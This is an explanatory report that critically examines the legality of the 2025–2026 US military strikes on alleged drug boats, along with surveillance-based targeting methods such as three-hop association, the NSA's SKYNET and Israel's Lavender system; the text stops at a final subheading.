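On 2 September 2025 the United States began killing people at sea whom it accuses of smuggling drugs. By 1 December 2026 the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to CNN's *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). A strike on 30 November killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026), and another on 5 December killed two. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) gives a lower total of at least 248, even after the 5 December strike.

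Outsiders depend largely on military announcements for information about the strikes. The fullest breakdown is in *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for WOLA, a human rights group that opposes the strikes. It lists 63 attacks on 67 boats up to 14 July 2026, including 44 in the eastern Pacific and 17 in the Caribbean. Twenty-eight people survived the initial explosions. American forces killed two of them with a second strike, rescuers recovered three, and the other 23 are presumed dead.

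*Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, describes the orders that made drug-trafficking groups military targets. On 25 July 2025, President Trump authorised the military to use force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring anyone to identify the people aboard. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued its opinion on 5 September, three days after the first strike. Government lawyers had met about the plan in July, so some version of the advice probably existed before the strike.

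### The strike of 2 September

The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) reconstructs the first attack from officials' accounts. A 40-foot speedboat carrying eleven men left San Juan de Unare, on Venezuela's Paria peninsula, at night. Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said it was probably heading for Trinidad or another Caribbean country. A secret American aircraft that looked like a civilian plane followed the boat, flying low enough for the men to notice. They turned back towards Venezuela. Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), consulted his command's senior lawyer and ordered the attack.

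Two men climbed onto a piece of the overturned hull and drifted on it for about 45 minutes. People who attended Bradley's briefings said the men had waved their arms. Bradley consulted the lawyer again, and she reportedly advised that a further strike would be lawful. A second missile killed both men, and two more sank what was left of the boat. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking said he had not interpreted the waving as a "two-arm surrender".

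That explanation does not resolve the legal objection, because shipwreck puts a person out of the fight whether or not he surrenders. Bradley also told lawmakers that the men probably thought their engine had exploded, since they would not have known that the aircraft had attacked them. If so, they could hardly have been fighting it. The Pentagon's own *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

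The Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, defended Bradley by saying he had acted to ensure that the boat "was destroyed and the threat to the United States was eliminated", Olay (2025) reported in *Pentagon Provides Update on Operation Southern Spear*. She added that the campaign complied with American and international law and that military and civilian lawyers at every level had approved it. But according to press reports that Isacson and Walsh cite, the top lawyer at Southern Command, which runs American military operations in most of Latin America, raised concerns before the strikes began and more senior officials overruled him.

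### The terrorist label

The government has not published its full legal case, so the public knows it through notices to Congress, officials' speeches and press accounts of the Justice Department's opinion. Officials say they have designated the groups as terrorists and that the groups' trafficking amounts to an armed attack. They say the United States is therefore in an armed conflict with the groups, and that the boat crews are enemy fighters. The Justice Department's lawyers reportedly added that the drugs themselves are a lawful target.

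On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered the State Department to begin designating drug-trafficking groups as foreign terrorist organisations. By July 2026 its list had 24 groups in the Americas, up from four when he took office. One of the first additions was Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that officials later linked to the boat hit in the September strike.

Designation lets the government block a group's assets, keep its members out of the country and prosecute people who knowingly support it. Corn (2025), a former senior adviser to the US Army on the law of war, applauds the designations for those reasons in *Why U.S. Strikes Against Drug Boats Matter*, although he considers the strikes unlawful. In August 2025, Rubio said the label also allowed the government to use the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department against the groups, but no American statute gives it that effect. Just Security's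 *Expert Q&A on U.S. Military Actions in Venezuela and Boat Strikes* (2025) states that the designation carries only non-lethal penalties and does not create an armed conflict.

The military works from a separate, secret list of "designated terrorist organizations", which also has 24 entries. Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer, told the Washington Post that the term had no basis in law and that officials had invented it as a source of targeting authority. Because the list is secret, journalists who establish which gang a dead man worked for may still be unable to check whether that gang was on it.

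Officials can reply that they do not rely on the label alone, since their notices to Congress also assert self-defence and an armed conflict. That is a fair reading of the notices, but it means that the label only selects the groups and that the right to kill their members needs another legal basis.

### Drug trafficking as an armed attack

In his letter to Congress after the first strike, Trump wrote that the cartels had caused tens of thousands of American deaths over decades. He said some states in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the threat, and that the United States was acting in self-defence. A later notice called the trafficking itself an armed attack. American diplomats told the UN Security Council that the operations were consistent with Article 51 of the UN Charter.

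The number of deaths is the strongest support for the government's claim of an armed attack. Corn puts the toll from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, at about 80,000 Americans a year. If a foreign group killed that many people with bombs, nobody would dispute that the United States could defend itself, and it may seem arbitrary for that right to depend on the means of killing. The law has also adapted before, in response to al-Qaeda. According to *Attacking Drug Boats* (Corn and Watkin, 2025), at least two commentators on international law have endorsed the government's claim, and an editorial presented its use of wartime powers as a logical next step.

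Corn and Watkin, once the Canadian military's top lawyer, reply that an attack is an intentional act of violence. The September 11 hijackers used airliners as weapons. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons facilities in 2018 because the Syrian government was using chemicals to kill people. A trafficker, by contrast, sells a dangerous product to people who want to buy it and has a commercial reason to keep them alive. The harm may be as great as a war's, but whether something is an armed attack depends on what the attacker does as well as on how many people die.

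The drug deaths cited in the official argument also have little to do with the boats. The Drug Enforcement Administration told the Pentagon's inspector general that it had no information that Venezuela was a source of fentanyl. Nearly all the fentanyl Americans use comes from Mexico. The boats in the Caribbean mostly carry Colombian cocaine bound for Europe, according to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report published for the American Society of International Law. Cocaine also kills Americans, and the Pacific routes matter more for the American market. Still, a government that claims self-defence should be able to connect its targets to the harm it is defending against.

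Trump's reference to states that are "unwilling or unable" to act does not help justify the boat strikes, because the boats were in international waters, not another country's territory. For the same reason, Just Security's specialists conclude that the strikes do not breach the UN Charter's ban on force between states. The self-defence claim therefore matters less than its prominence suggests. Even if it succeeded, it would not show that American forces may kill a particular crew on sight, which would require an armed conflict.

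### An armed conflict with the cartels

The administration declared in the notices to Congress that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with the designated groups. It based this claim on the "cumulative effects" of their hostile acts against Americans and friendly countries. At the Security Council, an American diplomat called the cartels well organised and violent, with "extensive paramilitary capabilities".

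The Justice Department's lawyers reportedly went further. According to Isacson and Walsh's reconstruction from press reports, the lawyers argue that the groups want to kill Americans and destabilise allied governments, and that they traffic drugs to pay for that struggle. This reverses the usual view that cartels use violence to protect a business. The lawyers need an argument like this because a group that sells drugs for money and sometimes shoots at police looks like a criminal gang.

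In principle, a state can be in an armed conflict with a cartel. Corn sees no legal barrier to an armed conflict with a narcotics group that operates across borders, at least on the view the United States has taken since 2001. The Just Security specialists do not think the boats' distance from American shores matters. They accept that the violence of American strikes could count towards the required intensity if the other side is an organised armed group.

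The remaining problem is factual. An American intelligence assessment from April 2025 described Tren de Aragua as decentralised and made up of "loosely-organized cells of localized, individual criminal networks". A group organised that way is unlikely to be able to plan and direct military operations. The gangs also have not fought American forces. As a practical test, Corn proposes asking whether a group has overwhelmed the police or is about to. He and Watkin say a conflict with Tren de Aragua would be plausible if the gang were mounting armed operations against American authority, but they find no sign of that.

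The Just Security specialists explain that each group must meet the tests for armed conflict separately, unless several of them are fighting in coordination. The government therefore cannot combine the "cumulative effects" of 24 organisations, some of which compete with one another, to establish a single war.

The Justice Department's description fits a few armed groups in the region. Colombia's ELN and the factions that broke away from the FARC are guerrillas who fund an insurgency partly through drugs. An American campaign against them in defence of Colombia would have a more defensible basis, but only if Colombia asked for help. Its president at the time, Gustavo Petro, called the boat strikes murder.

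The administration has also told Congress that the strikes are not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval. It is awkward to describe a conflict as intense enough to allow killing on sight but too minor to count as hostilities, though the two claims do not strictly contradict each other because they concern different bodies of law.

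### The crews as "unlawful combatants"

Even if there is an armed conflict with a cartel, the government must still show that the people in the boats are the cartel's fighters. In its notices to Congress, the government calls them "unlawful combatants", a term for people who fight without the legal privileges of soldiers. Southern Command told The Intercept that everyone killed was "an affiliated member" of a designated terrorist organization and was moving illicit goods along known trafficking routes.

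The case for treating drug couriers as targets would start from the Pentagon's broad view of membership, which treats travel along a group's secret routes as a sign of belonging to it. A courier who regularly moves a group's main source of income does work similar to an army supply unit's. If an army's truck drivers are lawful targets at any time, a cartel's boat crews might be too.

The comparison with supply troops fails because those troops bring an army what it needs to fight, while the boatmen bring cocaine to customers. The Just Security specialists would allow attacks on members of a cartel's fighting wing, if it had one, but not on others merely for transporting drugs, because that is not direct participation in hostilities. Officials stretched the category further with the word "affiliate". In later classified briefings about the September strike, they said that only one of the eleven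 men was a member of a designated terrorist organization and that the other ten were affiliates. Two officials who heard this had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might make someone an affiliate. Representative Sara Jacobs recalled hearing that an affiliate could be "three hops away" from a known member.

These labels also appear to require only modest evidence. Hegseth's order reportedly calls for "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members or affiliates, a looser standard than the near certainty required by Obama's rules for strikes outside war zones. In June 2026 Senator Tim Kaine revealed that the military uses three criteria for these strikes and that evidence of drugs on board is not one of them. Senator Rand Paul added that weapons are not a criterion either. The Washington Post had earlier reported that analysts consider drugs when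 they assess affiliation. Both accounts can be true if drugs are one possible clue to affiliation but are not required for a strike.

The government describes the people on the boats as enemy combatants, but its treatment of survivors is hard to reconcile with that description. During an armed conflict, a state may hold captured enemy fighters without trial until the fighting ends. American forces have rescued three men from struck boats and held none of them. They returned a Colombian and an Ecuadorian home in October 2025 and handed the third man to Costa Rica in March 2026. Ecuadorian officials said the Americans gave them no evidence that could justify detaining their citizen, and they freed him within hours. After a Pentagon briefing, Representative Adam Smith concluded that "you need less evidence to kill somebody than you do to hold them". A former drug enforcement agent offered a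 different explanation, suggesting that a trial would expose intelligence sources, which is a legitimate concern.

### The cocaine as the target

Justice Department lawyers reportedly argued that the strikes target the cocaine rather than the crews, and that the cocaine is a military target because it earns money for groups at war with the United States. Under this reasoning, anyone killed on the boat is either an enemy casualty or, if a civilian, collateral damage. Their opinion also reportedly includes a long section on how service members could defend themselves if charged over the killings.

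This step has more precedent than any other in the official argument. The United States has long claimed that it may attack goods that sustain an enemy's war effort. This is a minority view, though one of the specialists in the Just Security Q&A shares it. If a cartel were really at war with the United States and spent its cocaine income on fighting, an American commander could make a serious argument for destroying a warehouse full of cocaine.

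A strike on a boat with people in it is harder to justify. The argument that the cocaine sustains a war depends on there being a war, so it cannot strengthen the weak claim that an armed conflict exists. If the crew are civilians, the commander must also weigh their lives against the military advantage of destroying one cargo. Rubio has said that traffickers expect to lose about two per cent of their cargo and build the loss into their costs. By that account, losing one load hardly affects the group's finances. A commander who can seize the cocaine without killing anyone must consider doing that first.

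Officials have undermined the theory that the cocaine is the target. The military does not require evidence of cocaine before it attacks. Rubio defended the first strike by saying "What will stop them is when you blow them up", and in October 2025 Trump said of people who bring drugs into the United States, "We're going to kill them." These remarks describe a policy of deterring smugglers by killing them. Lawyers cannot easily treat the deaths as incidental when the president presents them as the aim.

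The theory also bears on the second strike of 2 September, because a commander might say that he fired at the remaining drugs and that the two men happened to be there. The Pentagon's Manual gives this argument some support, since under its rules shipwrecked military personnel generally do not count in a proportionality assessment. The Red Cross and the Just Security specialists reject that rule. Even under the Manual, commanders must take feasible precautions to spare the shipwrecked. The two men had been drifting in view for most of an hour, with no other vessel nearby.

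In December 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel wrote a separate opinion on the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the government later published it. Isacson and Walsh read it as claiming that the United States may kill civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities". If they are right, the lawyers now treat the people who carry the goods as lawful targets, and not only the goods. The Pentagon refused to treat the drivers who moved the Islamic State's oil that way.

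### How far the campaign resembles the one against al-Qaeda

Hegseth calls the designated groups "the 'Al Qaeda' of our hemisphere" and has promised to treat them as the United States treated al-Qaeda. The methods are largely the same. JSOC, which had hunted al-Qaeda with drones, carried out the first boat strike. The military appears to be using armed drones again, along with crewed gunships. Bradley told senators in April 2026 that the strikes draw on "the processes perfected over the last 25 years of persona targeting" (attacks aimed at people) and confirmed that the National Security Agency plays a significant part.

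Briefers again use terms from the war on terror, such as "facilitators" and "enablers". Officials in the Obama administration's targeting meetings were unsure whom these terms covered. The government again keeps its target list and main legal opinion secret and describes everyone it kills as an enemy. Sarah Yager, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disputes the claim that the targeting process was perfected, because human rights groups spent two decades documenting civilian deaths from bad intelligence and faulty assumptions.

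The legal resemblance is much weaker. Al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people in the September 11 attacks, and Congress had authorised force against those responsible. When officials added "associated forces", they still had to claim that each group had joined al-Qaeda's fight. Congress has passed no such law against the cartels, and no cartel has carried out a comparable attack. Al-Qaeda also used violence to change American policy, whereas the cartels want to make money. Motive alone does not decide whether a group can be at war, but this one makes the official claim that the cartels are trying to kill Americans much harder to believe.

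Presidents of both parties had already used signature strikes to kill unidentified men far from any battlefield, often on thin evidence, which is why the methods were ready in 2025. But these strikes are a weak precedent because they were the most doubtful part of the earlier campaign. Their legal justification also depended on a war with al-Qaeda, so it does not cover strikes on cartels with which the United States is not at war.

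Corn and Watkin conclude that the government is breaking the law, not just stretching it. Their view is useful here because both supported the expansion of the law after 2001, and one of them proposed the term "transnational" armed conflict in 2005. They compare the threat from the cartels to a rifle and the threat from al-Qaeda to a cruise missile.

### Who has died

Few of the dead have been publicly identified. Relatives fear the gangs and, in Venezuela, the government, and many governments in the region have kept quiet. El CLIP, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism, has made the most complete effort to identify the dead, and by May 2026 it had at least partly identified twenty people.

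The Associated Press traced nine men from around Güiria, near where the first boat set out. Residents said that most were on their first or second trip and earned at least $500 for it. They included labourers, a fisherman and a motorcycle taxi driver. Two were low-level career criminals. Another was Luis Martínez, a 60-year-old crime boss who smuggled drugs and people and died in the strike of 2 September. He had been jailed in 2020 after a boat he was operating capsized, killing almost 25 people, including two of his sons.

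Of these men, Martínez best fits the official account, but even he may well have been a smuggler who did not belong to an enemy force. No reporting links him to Tren de Aragua. Jeremy McDermott of InSight Crime, which studies organised crime in the region, told the Washington Post that local gangs had driven Tren de Aragua out of the area and that those gangs are not among the designated groups.

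Some of the dead may not have been smugglers. Drug boats of this kind usually carry two or three people, so officials were puzzled from the start that the first one carried eleven. At a classified briefing that autumn, someone asked Rear Admiral Brian Bennett, who oversees special operations for the Joint Staff, whether the dead could have included victims of human trafficking. "They could be," he replied, according to two people who were there. Paria is a centre for trafficking people to Trinidad. Other officials thought that some of the men might have paid for a passage or got a lift. William Baumgartner, a retired rear admiral who once ran Coast Guard operations in the Caribbean, said the number of passengers should have been an obvious warning. Special Operations Command says it knows of no allegation that trafficking victims died in the strikes.

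Two Trinidadians, Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, died with four others on 14 October 2025. Both had been working in Venezuela and told their families they were coming home by boat. Their relatives are suing the United States. Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian fisherman, died on 15 September. His family denies that he trafficked drugs, though he sometimes piloted boats for other people and may not have known what was in this one.

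Most of the officials who spoke to The Intercept believed that the vessels were involved in illicit trafficking of some kind. The known cases suggest that the crews were largely poor men hired for a trip. Representative Jim Himes described them as "poor ex-fishermen who took 300 bucks to run a load of cocaine". Better intelligence about the cargo would not settle whether such men were fighters.

### The Coast Guard still boards boats

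The US Coast Guard still stops suspected drug boats in the same waters. Its crews first order a boat to halt, and if it flees, a marksman in a helicopter can shoot out the engines. The helicopter unit has stopped more than 1,000 boats this way in 25 years. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the Coast Guard intercepted a record 500,000 pounds of cocaine without killing anyone, according to the Just Security specialists.

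These boardings provide the only good check on American intelligence about boats, because searchers find out what is on board, while a missile usually destroys the evidence. The Coast Guard's acting commandant told Senator Paul that over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, about one in five of the vessels it stopped on suspicion of carrying contraband to the United States had none. At the same rate, about 16 of the 81 vessels the military has destroyed would have had no contraband. The real figure could be lower, because the military may choose its targets more carefully or because some crews threw their cargo overboard before the Coast Guard reached them. It could be higher, because the military does not require evidence of drugs.

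Rubio answers that boarding boats does not work. Joseph Humire, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in March 2026 that movements of drug vessels had fallen by 20 per cent in the Caribbean and 25 per cent in the eastern Pacific since the strikes began. Isacson and Walsh find no matching effect on the American cocaine market or on seizures at the border, and note that traffickers can switch to container ships, overland routes or short trips along the coast. Even if Humire's figures are right, they show that the strikes deter some boats, not that the United States lacked a less violent way to stop them. Baumgartner and another former officer argue that the only flaw in boarding boats was a shortage of ships and aircraft.

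Southern Command has told the Pentagon's inspector general that it cannot publicly explain how it chooses between boarding a boat and destroying it. In February 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would stop using the main maritime drug law to prosecute crews the Coast Guard caught, and would send them home instead. Two men doing the same job in the same week may therefore be killed or sent home without charge, depending on which part of the American government finds them.

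### Ecuador's decree and the response of other governments

Ecuador declared an armed conflict with gangs well before the United States did. In January 2024 a powerful gang leader disappeared from prison, and gunmen stormed a television studio during a live broadcast. President Daniel Noboa responded with Decree 111, which recognised an "internal armed conflict", named 22 gangs as terrorist organisations and ordered the armed forces to neutralise them. Like Trump, he labelled a whole list of groups as terrorists at once and claimed to be at war with all of them.

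Noboa had stronger evidence that the violence was intense enough to count as an armed conflict. The gangs were attacking Ecuadorian officials and civilians with guns and explosives, and gunmen had murdered a presidential candidate five months earlier. He was also acting on his own territory, so he did not need to claim self-defence against a foreign threat. But a decree cannot create an armed conflict, and it is unlikely that all 22 gangs were both organised like an armed force and fighting the state intensely enough. Ecuadorian soldiers have to treat members of any gang that does not meet both conditions as criminal suspects.

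Other governments have supported the American campaign, which is different from declaring a conflict of their own. In March 2026, 12 Latin American and Caribbean states joined a political grouping that Washington calls the Shield of the Americas, and at least 16 joined a military coalition against the cartels. The Dominican Republic helped find at least one boat that American forces destroyed. Trinidad's prime minister has backed the strikes despite the deaths of Trinidadians. Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, invited American forces to work with his own on land. Also in March 2026, the two countries raided what they took for a traffickers' camp in northern Ecuador, but the New York Times found that it was a dairy farm.

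Several of the United States' closest allies have limited their help with its strikes on drug boats, partly because a state that knowingly helps with an unlawful killing can also be responsible for it. Britain reportedly paused some intelligence sharing in the autumn of 2025. The Dutch government has barred the use of bases in Aruba and Curaçao for the strikes. Canada still works with the U.S. Coast Guard on boarding drug boats, but does not want its intelligence used to strike them.

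## How surveillance data is used to pick out people as targets

The same intelligence report can be used to send a coastguard cutter or a drone to a boat. Armed forces draw up target lists from such reports, along with phone records, intercepted calls and camera footage. Analysts can start from a known member of a group and trace that person's contacts, or use software to score a whole population by how closely each person resembles known members. Both methods require someone to decide who counts as a member before the search begins.

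### What agencies may collect

Recording a man's calls, even for years, does not give an intelligence agency or anyone else the right to kill him. That right has to come from the law of war or from an immediate threat to life. The difference is easy to miss when officials use the word "terrorist" to justify both surveillance and killing.

The broadest American surveillance power in this area has been Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008. It let the government order American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Instead, a special court approved the government's procedures for all targets once a year. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that agencies use Section 702 to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners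 a year. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results.

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and widened FISA's definition of foreign intelligence to include information about the international production, distribution or financing of cocaine, opioids and other drugs that drive overdose deaths. Agencies could already collect information on traffickers, but they had to connect it to another subject, such as terrorism or foreign affairs. The change came nine months before President Trump ordered the terrorist designations and does not depend on them, so a smuggler's messages could count as foreign intelligence even if his gang was not on a terrorist list.

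Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after the House of Representatives failed to extend it, but the surveillance continues. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) noted that a court had already approved collection until March 2027. Such approvals stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), so companies must keep handing over messages.

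Some lawmakers want to renew the warrantless surveillance power before a new Congress with a Democratic majority can reform it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach an extension to the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names Representative Jim Himes as a supporter. Himes nevertheless appears to doubt the killings, since he described the boat crews as poor ex-fishermen.

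If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the current approval runs out. To get one, it will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. FISA counts a group engaged in international terrorism as a foreign power, but not a group that only traffics drugs. Officials may find the terrorist label more useful than they did under Section 702. But FISA defines terrorism by conduct, so a judge would still have to consider what the group does.

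A 1981 executive order, rather than these rules, governs most interception that the agencies do entirely abroad, such as picking up a radio call at sea. They generally need no court order to target foreigners this way. Some of the intelligence behind the boat strikes may come from such interception, since Admiral Bradley has confirmed that the National Security Agency (NSA) plays a significant part.

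The CIA's drone flights over Mexico also began before the designations. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that the agency had started them under President Biden and expanded them under Trump to look for fentanyl laboratories. The drones were unarmed, and the CIA passed what it found to Mexican officials. Footage from such flights can be used to record who visits a building and when, known as a pattern of life. That record would also help someone plan an attack, though the attack would need its own legal basis.

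In September 2025 Trump issued NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism. It directs the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate networks behind political violence and the Treasury to trace their money. It lists anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and extremism on migration, race and gender as common threads in such violence. The attorney general may recommend groups for designation as domestic terrorist organisations, although Congress has created no such legal category. The memorandum does not authorise lethal force, but it makes investigators more likely to open files on people because of their opinions, their associates or a donation.

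Labeling traffickers as terrorists seems to have mainly changed the intelligence agencies' priorities and what officials were prepared to do with the intelligence collected. Secretary of State Rubio said that the label allowed the government to use these agencies against traffickers, but they already had most of the powers they needed.

### Selection by association

Analysts call each link between two people a hop. If a trafficker phones his accountant, the accountant is one hop from him. The accountant's cousin is two hops away, and the cousin's mechanic is three.

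After the September 11 attacks, NSA analysts searched Americans' phone records by starting from a suspicious number and following its contacts. They could look at records up to three hops, or links between contacts, away until President Obama reduced the limit to two in 2014. Those searches were meant to produce leads for investigators to check. Pentagon officials have reportedly used the same measure to justify killing people at sea. At a congressional briefing quoted in *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels*, they said that a connection "as much as three hops away from a known member" was enough. It is unclear what they count as a connection, and sharing a bank account with a gang member is much stronger evidence than a single phone call.

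Three hops can reach a very large number of people. Suppose that everyone has *d* contacts and that these contacts never overlap. One gang member has *d* contacts. Each of them leads to *d* − 1 new people, because one of their own contacts is the member himself, and each of those people leads to another *d* − 1. The total is:

*d* + *d*(*d* − 1) + *d*(*d* − 1)(*d* − 1)

If each person has 50 contacts, the total is 50 + 2,450 + 120,050, or 122,550 people. With ten contacts each, the total is 910, and with a hundred it is 990,100.

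In real networks, contacts overlap because people's friends tend to know one another. If half of the contacts at the second and third steps were repeats, the total for 50 contacts would fall to about 31,000. But a taxi driver or a shopkeeper may have hundreds of contacts and link people who have never met.

Officials have not claimed a right to attack everyone within three hops of a gang member, and the people they killed were on boats that analysts had judged suspicious. The three-hop test may therefore do little to narrow the choice of targets. In a small port where smugglers hire local men, most residents are probably within three hops of a smuggler, including the fishermen, the priest and the police. Because the test can't separate a gang's fighters from their neighbours, the decision to strike must depend mainly on the boat and its route.

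Pentagon officials also told Representative Sara Jacobs that they only needed to show "a connection to a DTO [designated terrorist organization] or affiliate", according to The Intercept (2025). If a connection makes someone an affiliate, and a connection to an affiliate is also enough, it is hard to see where the category ends.

The notice to Congress about the strike of 15 September 2025, published by Just Security (2025), calls the vessel "affiliated". A boat's owner, pilot and passengers may have little to do with one another. Alejandro Carranza, the Colombian fisherman who sometimes piloted boats for others, was one of the people who died that day. Analysts could have correctly identified who owned or hired the boat and still had no good reason to treat him as an enemy.

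### Selection by score

Following contacts only works if analysts already know a member of the group. A scoring system can also pick out people with no known link to a member, because it looks for people who behave like members. This resembles a signature strike, except that software finds the pattern.

An early example is SKYNET, an NSA programme that became public in 2015 through slides leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The slides, from 2012, describe an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The software examined records from about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. It analysed whom people called, when they called and where the phone was, but not what they said.

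The software used these records to calculate around 80 features of each person's phone use, including overnight trips, visits to particular places, travel on certain days of the week, a habit of only receiving calls, and frequent changes of handset or SIM card. Each of these has innocent explanations, so the software looked for combinations that the known couriers shared.

The developers had only seven known couriers. They trained the software on six and tested whether it could pick out the seventh among 100,000 phones chosen at random. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, the false positive rate, meaning the share of everyone else wrongly flagged, was 0.18 per cent. It fell to 0.008 per cent when the developers added phone numbers from intelligence reports to the training data.

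Even these low rates produce thousands of false matches when applied to 55 million people. If 100 of those people were couriers, the software would find 50 of them. At the higher rate, it would also flag about 99,000 other people, so only about one in 2,000 of those flagged would be a courier. At the lower rate, it would flag about 4,400 others, and about one in 89 of those flagged would be a courier. The true number of couriers is unknown, so the table also gives results for larger numbers.

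| Assumed number of couriers | Couriers the software would flag | Couriers as a share of everyone flagged (0.18% false positive rate) | Couriers as a share of everyone flagged (0.008% false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Al-Qaeda's leaders are very unlikely to have had 10,000 couriers, so almost no one on such a list would have been a courier. The error rates are also unreliable. Seven people are too few to measure how many couriers the software misses, and couriers the NSA had already found may have behaved differently from those it had not.

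One of the highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The records of his travel and calls may have been accurate, but a reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to travel to meet militants and stay in touch with them, so in phone records he can look like one of their couriers.

There is no public evidence that a SKYNET score alone ever led to a strike. The slides describe preliminary results, and analysts could have checked the names against other intelligence. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed Zaidan's lawsuit over his alleged place on the American kill list, finding that he had offered only speculation to connect that list with SKYNET. A list that is 99 per cent wrong can still help an analyst who would otherwise have to search 55 million phones, but it becomes dangerous when someone with the power to order strikes treats it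 as a list of enemies.

### Lavender

Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* in April 2024 that Israeli officers had come close to doing this in Gaza. The investigation, for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with the military's targeting software during the war.

According to these officers, the military had previously used the term "human target" only for senior commanders, whom it could bomb at home even if civilians were there. Before each attack, an officer had to gather evidence of the man's role and find out where he lived and when he was home. After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the military made every operative in Hamas's armed wing a human target, whatever his rank. Analysts could investigate a few dozen commanders by hand, but not tens of thousands of junior fighters,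 most of whom they had not tracked before the war.

The law of war partly supports this first expansion, since even a junior fighter in Hamas's armed wing can be a lawful target at home. But pursuing all of these fighters required so many names that only software could produce them.

Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Its developers gave it information on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it looked for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, lists characteristics that a system like this could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often changing address. Civilians also have reason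 to change phones and addresses, because the war has driven most of the population from their homes.

Human Rights Watch (2024) linked Lavender to a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. The developers mark some people as militants and leave everyone else unmarked, because the rest are mostly civilians but include some militants whom the military has not identified. The software then looks for unmarked people who resemble the marked ones. This suits a search for hidden members of a group, but if the developers have no reliable set of confirmed civilians, they cannot easily measure how often the software wrongly flags a civilian.

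Israeli forces also scanned faces at checkpoints in Gaza. According to whistleblowers cited in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the software wrongly matched civilians to wanted militants, which led to arrests. It is not known whether these scans feed into Lavender. Even if the software identified someone correctly, soldiers would still need to know whether they could lawfully attack him.

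#### The 10 per cent error

At first, analysts used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. Abraham's sources said commanders then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

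If the 10 per cent error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked by mistake. The rate is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. If staff checked 300 names, for example, the true rate could plausibly be about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

This 10 per cent figure is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, whereas a false positive rate is the share of all non-members whom the system marked. A false positive rate of 10 per cent in Gaza would have put more than 200,000 civilians on the list. If 3,700 people were wrongly marked, the false positive rate was about 0.16 per cent, close to the higher of SKYNET's two rates. The Israeli list was far more accurate than SKYNET's would have been because Gaza had tens of thousands of militants in a population of 2.3 million, while the NSA was looking for a handful of couriers among 55 million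 phone users.

Lavender wrongly marked some people as militants because they had the same name and nickname as one, or used a phone that had once belonged to one. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the most common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". The system also wrongly classed police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives as Hamas operatives because they communicated in similar ways. One source asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without being paid, should count as an operative.

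#### A movable threshold

Officers had to choose the score at which a person became a target. B. said that on days when they ran short of targets they attacked "at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at them to produce more. The number of targets kept changing because, in his words, "it depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Under a broader definition, the system began to flag civil defence workers and police officers, who B. said helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

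Lowering the threshold probably also makes the list less accurate, because the people it adds look less like the known militants. Suppose a strict threshold gives 25,000 names, 10 per cent of them wrong, and a lower one adds 12,000 more, 30 per cent of them wrong. The full list would then have 6,100 errors, or about 16 per cent of its names. The military's reported error rate came from a sample taken early in the war, so it may not describe the list at its longest.

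#### The 20-second check

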